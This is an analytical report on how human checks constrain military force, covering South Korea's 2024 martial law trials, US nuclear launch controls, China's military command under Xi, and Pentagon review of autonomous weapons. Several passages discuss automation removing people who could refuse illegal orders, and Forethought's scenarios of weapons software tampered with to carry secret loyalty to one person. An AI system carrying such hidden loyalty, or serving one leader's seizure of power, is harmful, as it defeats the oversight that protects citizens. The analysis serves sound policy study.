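| Bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years (Supreme Court, July 2026) | Final |
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment (district court, February 2026) | Appeal verdict due on 26 January 2027 |
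| The drone flights | 23 years, down from 30 (Seoul High Court, 4 December 2026) | Yoon's lawyer says he will go to the Supreme Court |

In the insurrection case, the district court found that Yoon had illegally used troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and establish unchecked rule for a "considerable time", according to Arab News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*. Prosecutors want the appeal court to impose the death penalty, although South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports Yoon's defence that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he meant it to warn an opposition he accused of abusing its power in the legislature. A separate indictment accuses him of making officials justify martial law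 to the United States and other partners.

In the drone case, the High Court also sentenced the former minister to 23 years and Yeo to ten. The drone commander received two and a half years, suspended for four years, and the defence ministry had already dismissed him. Prosecutors left junior and field-grade officers out of the case, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Indicts Yoon on General Treason Charges*.

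In 2025 the defence ministry decorated several of the officers who held back on 3 December, including Cho. By then Yoon had lost office and his liberal rival Lee Jae Myung had won the presidency. If martial law had lasted, the same conduct could have brought charges of disobeying orders, and none of these officers could know at midnight whether it would last.

The government has also abolished the unit, the Drone Operations Command. *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances* (Park, 2026) reports that an advisory panel recommended this because the command overlapped with the armed services, and that a new Defense Drone Agency replaced it in November 2026. The ministry had set up the panel to examine units linked to martial law, but the reason given for abolishing the command was inefficiency. Abolition removes one unit that a minister could easily use for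 a secret operation, but it does not by itself stop a future minister from giving a secret order to another small unit.

### Which steps needed people

Yoon came fairly close to preventing the vote. The vote required 151 lawmakers and 190 were present, so the troops would have had to keep out or remove another 40. They had about two and a half hours to do it, and a delay to the helicopters used up 40 minutes of that.

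Relaying orders would have been the easiest step to automate. An order to drag out lawmakers passed through several officers, some of whom softened it or held it back. Software that sent the order directly to each unit would have bypassed those officers, though soldiers would still have had to carry it out. The effect of automating flight clearance is less clear. A program that rejected any request without a stated purpose would have delayed the helicopters just as the colonel did, with no officer for army headquarters to pressure. But whoever controlled the program could have deleted the rule beforehand.

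Software could also have helped to find the politicians Yoon wanted to arrest, by matching faces on street cameras and tracking phones. A few operators can run such software, but people would still have had to make the arrests.

Yoon needed people most to blockade the National Assembly and clear its chamber. Armed drones could have threatened anyone who approached the fence, but the threat would have worked only if lawmakers believed that Yoon would have them shot. Clearing a crowded room without killing anyone means pushing through barricades and carrying people who struggle, and no military had robots that could do this in 2024. The autonomous weapons that existed could have killed lawmakers but not arrested them. A massacre might have prevented the vote, but it would also have ended any pretence that martial law was a warning, and could well have turned hesitant soldiers against him. Yoon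 therefore needed soldiers willing to manhandle lawmakers, and he did not have enough.

Even if robots had cleared the National Assembly for Yoon, ruling unchecked for a "considerable time" would have required civil servants, broadcasters and police across the country to keep working for him. A robot force at the Assembly could not have made them do that.

More automation would have made much less difference to the drone flights, because they already needed few people and the crews had no reason to refuse. The resistance came from staff officers at the Joint Chiefs, who had to receive the order and could argue about it. A minister who wanted to avoid them could have done so with the same drones if he had a unit that took its orders from him alone.

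## Nuclear launch control: locks against subordinates, few limits on the president

By design, only the president can authorise the use of a US nuclear weapon. Codes, locks and paired personnel make it very hard for anyone else, such as a rogue officer or a thief, to set one off, and they also guard against accidents. But they do little to restrain a president who gives the order. Engineers could put similar locks on autonomous weapons, so it matters whom those locks restrain.

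### From the president's decision to the weapon

If US sensors detect a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking officer) and other commanders. They describe the attack and his options, according to the Congressional Research Service. A military aide stays close to him with a case, the "football", that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, for an alternative. He can also order a strike when nobody has attacked, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

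The president then identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, which he reportedly carries on a card known as the "biscuit". This stops an impostor from ordering a strike, and an aide who stole the football could not use it without the card. But officers can use the codes only to confirm the president's identity, not to judge whether he is well informed, in his right mind or acting lawfully.

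*Trump Says He's the Most Powerful Man Ever*, a Common Dreams opinion article that opposes the whole system, describes how the order then reaches the forces. STRATCOM sends an encrypted "emergency action message" to missile launch centres, submarines and bombers, which each have their own procedures for authenticating it. The message contains authentication codes, the chosen strike option, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons. Encryption and authentication make it hard for an outsider to send a false order. If the unlocking codes travel with the message, a crew that wanted to fire without an order would not have them. The article estimates that a full launch order takes 5 to 15 minutes to carry out.

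The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, describes a two-person rule for access to the weapon itself. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present. Each must be able to detect an incorrect act by the other, so a technician who wanted to tamper with the weapon would need the other's help. If one technician in a thousand would tamper with a weapon, and the two people in a pair are independent, the chance that both would do it is one in a million. The chance is higher if the two are friends with the same grievance, which is one reason to screen staff as well as pair them. The Pentagon checks their medical fitness, personnel files and security background before assigning them, and keeps evaluating them afterwards.

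The U.S. Air Force describes permissive action links as coded locks that prevent a crew from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorised code. They guard against thieves and against a crew that acts without authorisation. An older Department of Defense manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), says more cautiously that such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so a thief with enough time and expertise might get past them.

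Other parts of the weapon protect mainly against accidents. The handbook describes "stronglinks", switches that keep electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. One lets energy through only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, and locks if it receives the wrong one. The weapon cannot store this pattern, so a human has to enter it. A second stronglink lets energy through only if the weapon senses that it is following its expected path, such as a ballistic missile's flight out of the atmosphere and back. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

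The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also says that people cleared to know how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority may not join a two-person team that could give them access to one. The armed services must certify procedures, personnel and software before they are used with nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy designs and produces the weapons, so a plot by subordinates would probably need people from several organisations.

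### Why a genuine order passes every check

All these safeguards check whether a launch order came from the president, but none checks whether the order is reckless. Even if a hundred people checked an order, a reckless one from the president would get past them all if they checked only that it was genuine. Pentagon policy names the president as the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons, and the Congressional Research Service says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

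Officers have a duty to consider whether an order is legal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written that military law binds them to follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. The laws of armed conflict apply to nuclear strikes, so a commander could object that a strike was unnecessary or would kill far too many civilians. The Congressional Research Service thinks such an objection is more likely to lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. A changed order could matter a great deal, for example if a president who wanted to destroy a city settled for a remote military base, but it depends on the president being willing to listen.

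If the president insists, the commander has minutes to decide whether refusing is a duty or a crime, with no court to consult. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, doubt that refusal would stop a determined president. They note in the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) that he could fire anyone who resisted and appoint a replacement. People further down the chain of command know less. A missile crew can confirm that a message is authentic but may not know what prompted it, much as the South Korean drone crews had no way to know why they were flying over Pyongyang.

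Screening could make refusal even less likely. Keeping unstable people away from nuclear weapons is sensible, but a supervisor might also judge someone unreliable for openly questioning whether an order would be lawful.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set out the limits of his role in a September 2021 memo to Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that he placed himself in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. He would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president was "fully informed" about its implications. A chairman could use the conference to argue, and might gain a little time by prolonging the explanation. But he might have only minutes, whereas South Korea's Joint Chiefs stalled over weeks. The president also doesn't need the chairman's agreement and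 can end the discussion at any time.

In April 2026, Larry Johnson, a former CIA officer, claimed on a podcast that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes at a meeting about Iran. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that the White House said this was false and that Newsweek found nothing to corroborate it. The article also notes that the claim conflicts with the established procedure, which gives the chairman no veto. An officer can obstruct an order without having the authority to do so, but there is no good reason to believe Johnson's claim. If a chairman did block an order, the few people who knew would probably have to keep it secret, so outsiders could find it hard to tell a real refusal from a rumour.

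### Proposals to make someone else agree

The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half as long. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to assess the warning and choose a response if he wanted to launch before the attack damaged US weapons or communications. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said the system was "not designed to debate the decision".

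According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides accept that a president under nuclear attack would not have time to seek anyone's approval. They disagree about cases where there would be time, especially a first strike. Andreasen and Lake note that Trump's attack on Iran in 2026 needed planning by many civilian and military officials, whereas a nuclear strike could need only his order and a few minutes.

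The mildest proposal, a 2022 bill, would have required the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8902*. The bill did not get past committee. Notice would let legislators protest a strike but would not give them the power to stop it.

Andreasen and Lake go further and want the president to consult a few senior cabinet members and legislators whenever possible. They also want a law requiring him to consult congressional leaders, or obtain Congress's authorisation, before using nuclear weapons first, with exceptions for cases such as a war that Congress has already declared or a truly imminent nuclear attack. They include legislators because a president who consults only his own appointees may hear no disagreement.

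Since 2017, members of Congress have also proposed several versions of a bill that would use their control of the budget. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the main clause, which bans federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota thinks this would help military leaders reject an order that came without proof of authorisation. He has a point, because an officer would only need to know whether Congress had authorised the strike, which is much easier to establish in ten minutes than whether the strike was proportionate.

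The bill's definition of first use covers any strike made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this seems to include a response to missiles still in the air, the one case in which everyone agrees there is no time to ask Congress. The drafters could fix this by adding confirmed incoming attacks to the exception. The president could then avoid asking Congress only if both officials agreed that an attack was under way, although he could dismiss either of them.

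Opponents say that extra approvals would slow retaliation and so weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expects the United States to hesitate may be more willing to attack. This is a strong argument against requiring approval to respond to a large surprise attack. It is weaker for first use, when the president chooses the moment. Requiring Congress's consent for first use could still weaken deterrence, since an enemy planning a conventional attack on an ally might bet that Congress would not authorise a nuclear response. Supporters have to accept weaker deterrence in such cases or deny that the threat of first use is worth making.

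Some analysts question whether the president needs to launch quickly. They say the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. Submarines might survive an attack, so the president could wait for better information. Defenders of the present system reply that the president can already wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

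Requiring a second signature also creates a trade-off, because backup signatories make retaliation more reliable but the veto much weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that one named official must agree to every launch and there is a 5% chance that nobody can reach her in a crisis. Then 5% of justified retaliations fail. If any one of three officials may sign, and their chances of being out of reach are independent, the failure rate falls to about 0.01%. But a president who wants a reckless first strike can then ask all three. If each would independently refuse with probability 60%, the chance that all three refuse is only 22%. A law could avoid much of this trade-off by requiring the signature only for first use, when the president can wait for one particular person.

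### The law on AI and nuclear decisions

Congress has been more willing to limit AI's role in nuclear launches than the president's power to order them. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, passed in 2024, says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section is a statement of policy, not a ban, and sets no penalty. It also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient.

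In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey had proposed a broader amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that called for a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The enacted text mentions only execution. Suppose software wrongly reports a large attack and recommends a response, and the president follows the recommendation with eight minutes left. People then authenticate and carry out his order by hand. This would satisfy the principle in section 1638, although the software had largely shaped the decision. Requiring human action in a launch does have the useful side effect of keeping people in the process who could refuse.

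The law does not seem to have changed much since. Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the following year's act, does not mention launch authority or human control, though an overview could miss a minor clause. In 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next act included a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such a ban would leave the president's sole authority intact. The draft did not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would write into law the Pentagon's existing policy against removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce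 Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final defence act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Nuclear locks suit weapons that a military keeps under guard for decades and hopes never to use. But autonomous weapons are often cheap, and armed forces want to use large numbers of them. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was requesting $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

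Engineers could fairly easily give a drone a coded lock, but deciding who should hold the codes is harder. If every launch needed a code from the capital, troops under attack might wait too long, and an enemy could jam the message. The military would soon give codes to hundreds of junior officers or let software issue them automatically, and a valid code would no longer mean that a senior official had made a decision. A code for each mission would be more practical. A commander could enter it before take-off, and the drone would disarm itself after a few hours or if it left a set area, much as the second stronglink stays locked if a warhead strays from its path.

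Such a lock is easier to remove when it is software. A stronglink is a physical part, but a drone's area limit may be a line of code that the next update deletes. Somebody who can update ten thousand drones at once has far more power than somebody who holds the code for one, so the two-person rule would be most useful where engineers approve and send out updates, especially if the two people worked for different organisations. Having two people guard every drone would be much less practical, since militaries buy drones partly to use fewer people. It would also be hard to keep everyone who knows a drone's weaknesses away from it, because the engineers who find the flaws often have to write the fixes.

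Frequent use makes human approval less reliable too. An officer who approves forty launches a day will probably look less carefully at the fortieth than a missile crew would at the only launch order of its career. Rare faults would also recur. In a force that flies 100,000 missions a year, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 missions would cause about ten failures a year.

The argument from speed applies to fewer decisions about autonomous weapons. Approving a design, widening a list of targets or changing the software can usually wait a day for a second signature. Missile defence is an exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told the same hearing that he hoped a partly autonomous interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. That would leave no time to consult a second official about each shot, but two officials could agree beforehand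 on the conditions for firing.

The most dangerous feature to copy for autonomous weapons would be sole control of the codes. A president can't use a nuclear missile to arrest his opponents or hold a parliament building, so his nuclear authority is of little help in ruling his own country. If autonomous weapons could do these things and their locks shut out everyone else, he would have the openly loyal force that Forethought warns about. It would be safer to divide the codes between people who can't dismiss each other, such as a minister and an officer whom only the legislature can remove. This arrangement would probably need an exception for an attack already under way. A leader could invent an attack to use the exception, so somebody he can't dismiss would have to confirm that the attack was real.

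## China: party command of the armed forces under one chairman

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, owes its loyalty to the Communist Party, not to the state or its constitution. Xi Jinping leads the party and also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Since 2012 he has built up rules that send most major military decisions to him. The party sees it as a strength that controls bind everyone except the person at the top, and it punishes officers for weakening this arrangement. Critics of US nuclear launch procedures complain of the same arrangement in the United States.

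### What the chairman must approve

China formally has two Central Military Commissions, one for the party and one for the state, but they normally have the same members. The party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior members, picks the party commission, and the national legislature then confirms the same people for the state commission. Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, puts the gap between the two steps at four to six months, during which a crisis could in theory leave the army with two chairmen.

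Earlier leaders sometimes shared control. Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship for two years after Hu Jintao became party leader in 2002, and the commission's vice-chairmen had considerable freedom under both men. Mulvenon notes in *The Cult of Xi* that people spoke mockingly of a "vice-chairman responsibility system".

Xi controls the military through the "chairman responsibility system". It makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for all the commission's work, puts him in command of the armed forces and lets him decide every major question of defence. The state constitution has contained the principle since 1982, but the party added it to its own charter only in 2017.

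The commission has never published its detailed work rules, so Snape relies on a 2018 Chinese journal article that describes them. The chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, military budgets, and the development or import of major weapons. He must review and sign every document issued in the commission's name. He also approves the agenda of its main meetings, and a vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

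Developing a major autonomous weapon would therefore seem to need Xi's approval, and so would a military operation that used it. The article doesn't define "major", and Xi might never review a cheap drone.

One man can't oversee an army of this size alone, so the system also governs how information reaches him. Officers must request instructions on important matters and report back on what they did. Inspectors check whether officers complied, and in 2018 the commission sent out six teams solely to do this. Snape points out that too many requests for instructions can create a backlog.

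Xi also removed organisations that stood between him and the troops. From 2015 he broke up four powerful general departments, which had run the army's staff work, political work, logistics and weapons, and moved their functions into the commission. Li, in *The People’s Liberation Army as a Party Army*, adds that military discipline inspectors, prosecutors and courts now report directly to the chairman. This makes them more independent of the commanders they investigate, but not of Xi.

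### Commanders and commissars

Below the commission, every major unit has both a commander and a political commissar, an officer who represents the party. The two hold the same grade, and the commissar has the power to co-sign orders. A party standing committee makes the unit's major decisions. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) says this committee usually has five or six members. The commissar normally chairs it as secretary, with the commander as his deputy.

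It is unclear whether the commander or the commissar has a veto. Li writes that the committee votes, in which case a commissar who is outvoted has to help carry out the decision. T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command, says instead that both must agree on major decisions. Lim sees no clear way to settle a disagreement between them.

Specialists also disagree about whether the commander or the commissar has more power in practice. In *The PLA and Mission Command*, Wortzel (2024) argues that the commissar tends to dominate because he controls promotions, awards and the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Some scholars Lim cites think the commander usually wins, since he and his subordinates outnumber the political officers on the committee. Lim considers the evidence uncertain.

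In a crisis or war, the commander may act without consulting the committee, but he must report to it afterwards. The commissar's agreement matters most before the fighting, for instance when a committee discusses which targets a drone unit should prepare to attack. Once the unit is under fire, the commander can probably launch the drones on his own authority.

Li doubts that commissars supervise commanders well even in peacetime. Commissars come from the PLA's own ranks, report to superiors inside the PLA and depend on it for promotion. A unit's poor performance also reflects badly on its commissar, which gives him a reason to help the commander hide mistakes. According to Li, Xi's anti-corruption campaign has caught as many political officers as other kinds of officer.

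Lim, a Singaporean army major, compares commissars to the lawyers who advise American commanders, since both impose limits that are not purely military. But a lawyer is supposed to object to an illegal order whoever gives it. A commissar's job is to make sure the unit does what the party wants, which would include seeing that the commander obeyed an illegal order from the party's leader.

| Control | Whom it restrains | Main weakness |
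|---|---|---|
| Commissar's power to co-sign orders | The unit's commander | The commander can act alone in an emergency |
| Vote of the party standing committee | The commander and the commissar | The commander can act first and report later |
| Requests for instructions, and reports | Everyone below the chairman | Officers can hide bad news |
| Discipline inspectors, prosecutors and courts | Officers of every rank | They answer to the chairman |
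| The chairman's signature | The rest of the commission | Nobody has to countersign it |

A lieutenant colonel's unit thus makes decisions more collectively, at least in principle, than the commission does. The Central Committee has the formal power to replace the chairman, but its members would have to organise against a leader whose investigators can arrest them.

### The removals of 2023 to 2026

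Six officers joined Xi on the commission in October 2022, and five of them have since been purged. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his posts in October 2023. Miao Hua, who ran the PLA's political work, was under investigation by November 2024, and the party expelled him in October 2025 along with He Weidong, a vice-chairman. The wider purge began in 2023 in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến*, a Vietnamese article that draws on The New York Times.

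In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. On the day the news broke, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, accused the two generals of "seriously trampling on" the chairman responsibility system. State media reported Zhang's removal from the commission on 28 August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026).

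The Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, approved the findings against both men on 21 September. The official account, in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), is that they formed cliques, were disloyal and dishonest to the party, and took huge bribes for helping people win promotion. Military prosecutors now have the cases. In late October the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 of its full and alternate members, 16 of them senior military officials.

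The commission now has two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who is not known to be related to Zhang Youxia. Zhang Shengmin became a vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports. He spent decades as a commissar, then led the military's anti-corruption investigations, and has little experience of commanding operations. In November 2026 he told the whole PLA to uphold the chairman responsibility system and obey Xi, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News.

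Nobody outside the leadership can tell whether Zhang Youxia and Liu refused an order, took bribes, built a following of their own or simply lost Xi's trust. Xinhua's English report of the September findings doesn't repeat the January charge about the chairman responsibility system. That charge could cover many kinds of conduct. Snape suggests that even questioning one of Xi's military reforms could count as disloyalty under it.

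Officers also can't be sure that behaviour acceptable today will stay acceptable. Two former vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, came under investigation in Xi's first years, and the party then condemned them for weakening the chairman's authority, although vice-chairmen of their time had commonly exercised as much power as they did. An officer who softens or delays an order, as some South Korean colonels did in 2024, could face the same accusation years later.

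The party does honour some refusals, such as the commander Zhu De's refusal to follow a rival of Mao Zedong. In 1935 the rival, Zhang Guotao, tried to win Zhu over, but Zhu stayed with the party leadership. Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* describes how commentators use this story to teach loyalty.

Accounts differ on how much the latest removals changed. *Late Stalinism in Beijing* (Johnson, 2026) argues that they ended the last chain of military authority outside Xi's full control but made the regime more fragile. Snape thinks the rules had weakened the commission before the two generals were removed. An observer quoted by Mulvenon described a similarly weak commission in 2017, in which Xi made proposals and the other members merely passed them.

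Snape has the better case on formal power, since Xi could already overrule everyone. But Xi has lost two experienced generals who might have told him that a plan would fail, and their successors have good reason to be careful. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts in August. An acting commander who wants the permanent job is unlikely to contradict Xi, who decides whether to award it.

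### Trusting officers or trusting software

In its 2021 five-year plan, China told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for bringing AI and related technology into warfare. Speed is a large part of the attraction. If 500 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, somebody or something has to make 50 decisions a minute. Neither Xi nor a party committee could decide that fast, so they would have to set limits in advance and leave individual decisions to officers or software.

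Western armies often leave such choices to officers, under a doctrine called mission command. A superior sets the goal, and subordinates work out how to reach it as conditions change. Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel, examines a 2022 article by four PLA officers exploring the idea in *China Military Science*, a leading doctrinal journal. The officers quoted Engels on the importance of people over weapons and added lines from Mao and Xi, which Wortzel interprets as protection against being accused of copying the West. A 2021 PLA Daily article also described the benefits of letting subordinates choose their own methods.

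Wortzel doubts that the party will accept this. He argues that Xi wants innovation in weapons and in ways of controlling them but does not want officers to depart from central guidance. Wortzel expects the PLA to rely increasingly on automated decision-making to coordinate operations, which would expose it to cyberattack. He gives much stronger evidence of the party's distrust of initiative than of what its military software can do.

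China's diplomatic statements leave room for a lot of automation. In 2018 it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper that year defined such weapons narrowly. Among other things, humans had to be unable to intervene at any point in the task or to stop the weapon once it had started. A drone with a working off-switch would fall outside that definition, even if it chose every target itself. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover conventional weapons.

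A party that fears disloyalty might be slow to let machines decide when to attack. A commissar can object to a commander's plan before an attack, but he can't call off a drone that has lost its data link. If the drone attacked the wrong ship, it could start a war that the chairman hadn't ordered. People also have to write, test and update the drone's software, and a leader who has just purged the officers in charge of his missiles has little reason to trust the officers who certify it.

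The same fear could instead make machines attractive. They don't take bribes, sell promotions or form cliques, and if the chairman's orders went straight to them, no general could quietly withhold those orders. Somebody could still tamper with a machine so that it obeys the wrong person, as in Forethought's scenarios of secret loyalty, but a leader may find it easier to watch a few hundred engineers than two million soldiers.

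Which consideration matters more probably depends on what the software does. A program that sends Xi's orders directly to units and records who has complied would extend what he has been doing since 2015, and the party has little reason to resist it. A weapon that attacks while out of contact takes a decision away from him, so he is likely to want tight limits on where it can go and what it can hit. He might still accept it in a war over Taiwan, where jamming could cut off his forces and the alternative would be to trust the judgement of officers he barely knows. This is an inference from how Xi has reorganised the PLA, not from evidence about its weapons programmes.

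Better software might not give Xi more accurate information. If a commissar covers up a failed test, a program that summarises reports for the chairman will pass on the false result and may make it seem more authoritative.

Outsiders have almost no way to check any of this. They learn of the commission's rules through a journal article and of a general's offences through a few lines from a state news agency. Photographs of a new drone at a parade don't show whether it needs permission to fire or who can change that setting.

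## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and the power to waive it

The United States has published its main rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, while China keeps most of its rules for approving weapons secret. Under the directive, three top officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, can waive both approvals.

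The directive is Pentagon policy, not law. Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012 as deputy secretary. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The same office has therefore both approved the rule and granted waivers from it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one.

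### How much human judgement is appropriate

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service explains it as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. An officer might only need to switch on a ship's missile defences and watch them, while a drone that hunts vehicles near a town might need an operator to confirm each target.

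The directive has no scale for measuring judgement, so the officials who review a weapon decide how much is appropriate for it. The choice of reviewers therefore matters a great deal. A reviewer who distrusts a weapon can use the vague standard to refuse it, while one who wants it could find almost any level of judgement appropriate. Some of the directive's other requirements are firmer. The controls must show operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

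### Which weapons escape senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review because their operators select the targets. The directive also exempts two kinds of defensive weapon, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people. One kind protects bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from very fast or very numerous attacks. The other protects drones and other unmanned craft on operations. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that chooses which drones to disrupt. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones at all.

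The Pentagon presented the 2023 revision as modest, and its official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core of the directive had not changed. But the revision widened the defensive exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption for unmanned craft depends heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no senior official had approved the cannon. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

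Automatic air defences can now also be exempt from the review when they are located away from the base they protect and connected to it by a network. An article in Breaking Defense raises the concern that such a weapon could keep firing after the network fails, when its supervisor can no longer see what it is doing. The directive offers some protection because it requires supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. But if an enemy jammed the link, the supervisor could still be unable to stop the weapon.

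The armed service that develops a weapon makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt from senior review. The directive calls for a written record of that judgement but lets the service decide whether to ask a Pentagon working group for advice. A service that wanted to avoid senior review could describe an attack drone as one that defends other drones, and senior officials might never see it.

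Research is exempt in practice too. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. The exemption ends once a unit takes a prototype on real operations, because the directive then counts it as fielded.

### Six signatures for a swarm

Suppose the US Army wants a hypothetical munition called Starling. A truck launches 30 small drones, which spend up to 20 minutes searching 50 square kilometres for mobile air-defence launchers. The drones share what they detect, divide the launchers among themselves and dive into them, without an operator selecting individual launchers.

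Starling needs senior review. Its operator chooses only a class of vehicle, so it isn't semi-autonomous. It also attacks rather than defends, and it uses explosives.

The army may have flown early prototypes before it asks for approval. It needs the first approval by the start of formal development, which for most programmes comes after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. The army sends its request to the office of the under secretary for policy, and a working group helps to examine it. The group has representatives from ten offices, including the general counsel, the operational testers, the chief AI officer and several parts of the Joint Staff. It can advise on requests but cannot approve or block them.

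Approval requires the signatures of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. They check that a commander can limit where and how long the drones search, and that the design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, such as a fire engine that looks like a launcher from above. There must also be plans for realistic tests, and lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

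Two years later, the army has tested Starling and trained its operators. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance, signs in place of the research under secretary, and the other two officials sign again, making six signatures from four people. This time they need test results, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes that could make the weapon fail.

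None of the four officials can dismiss another, so each can refuse without fearing a colleague, but the president can remove any of them. The review would therefore be more likely to stop a weapon the army was too eager to build than one the president had personally demanded.

### Two signatures with a waiver

A year later the army wants Starling to hunt supply trucks as well. Trucks are a substantially different set of targets, so the new version needs approval at both stages again. It gets through development, but some of the drones dive at buses in the final tests. The under secretary for policy refuses to let the army field the new version, and then a war starts.

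In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewers may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The vice chairman asks for a waiver, and the deputy secretary grants it that afternoon. The truck-hunting version goes to the front even though the under secretary for policy still objects.

| Route | Who must agree | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Development and fielding | Under secretaries for policy, research and acquisition; vice chairman | 6, from 4 people |
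| Fielding only | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; vice chairman | 3, from 3 people |
| Waiver | Any one of those four, and the deputy secretary | 2, from 2 people |
| Exempt weapon | None of these officials | 0 |

Weapons that the Pentagon buys ready-made seem to need approval only before fielding, since the directive requires approval before development and again before fielding for weapons that the Pentagon develops.

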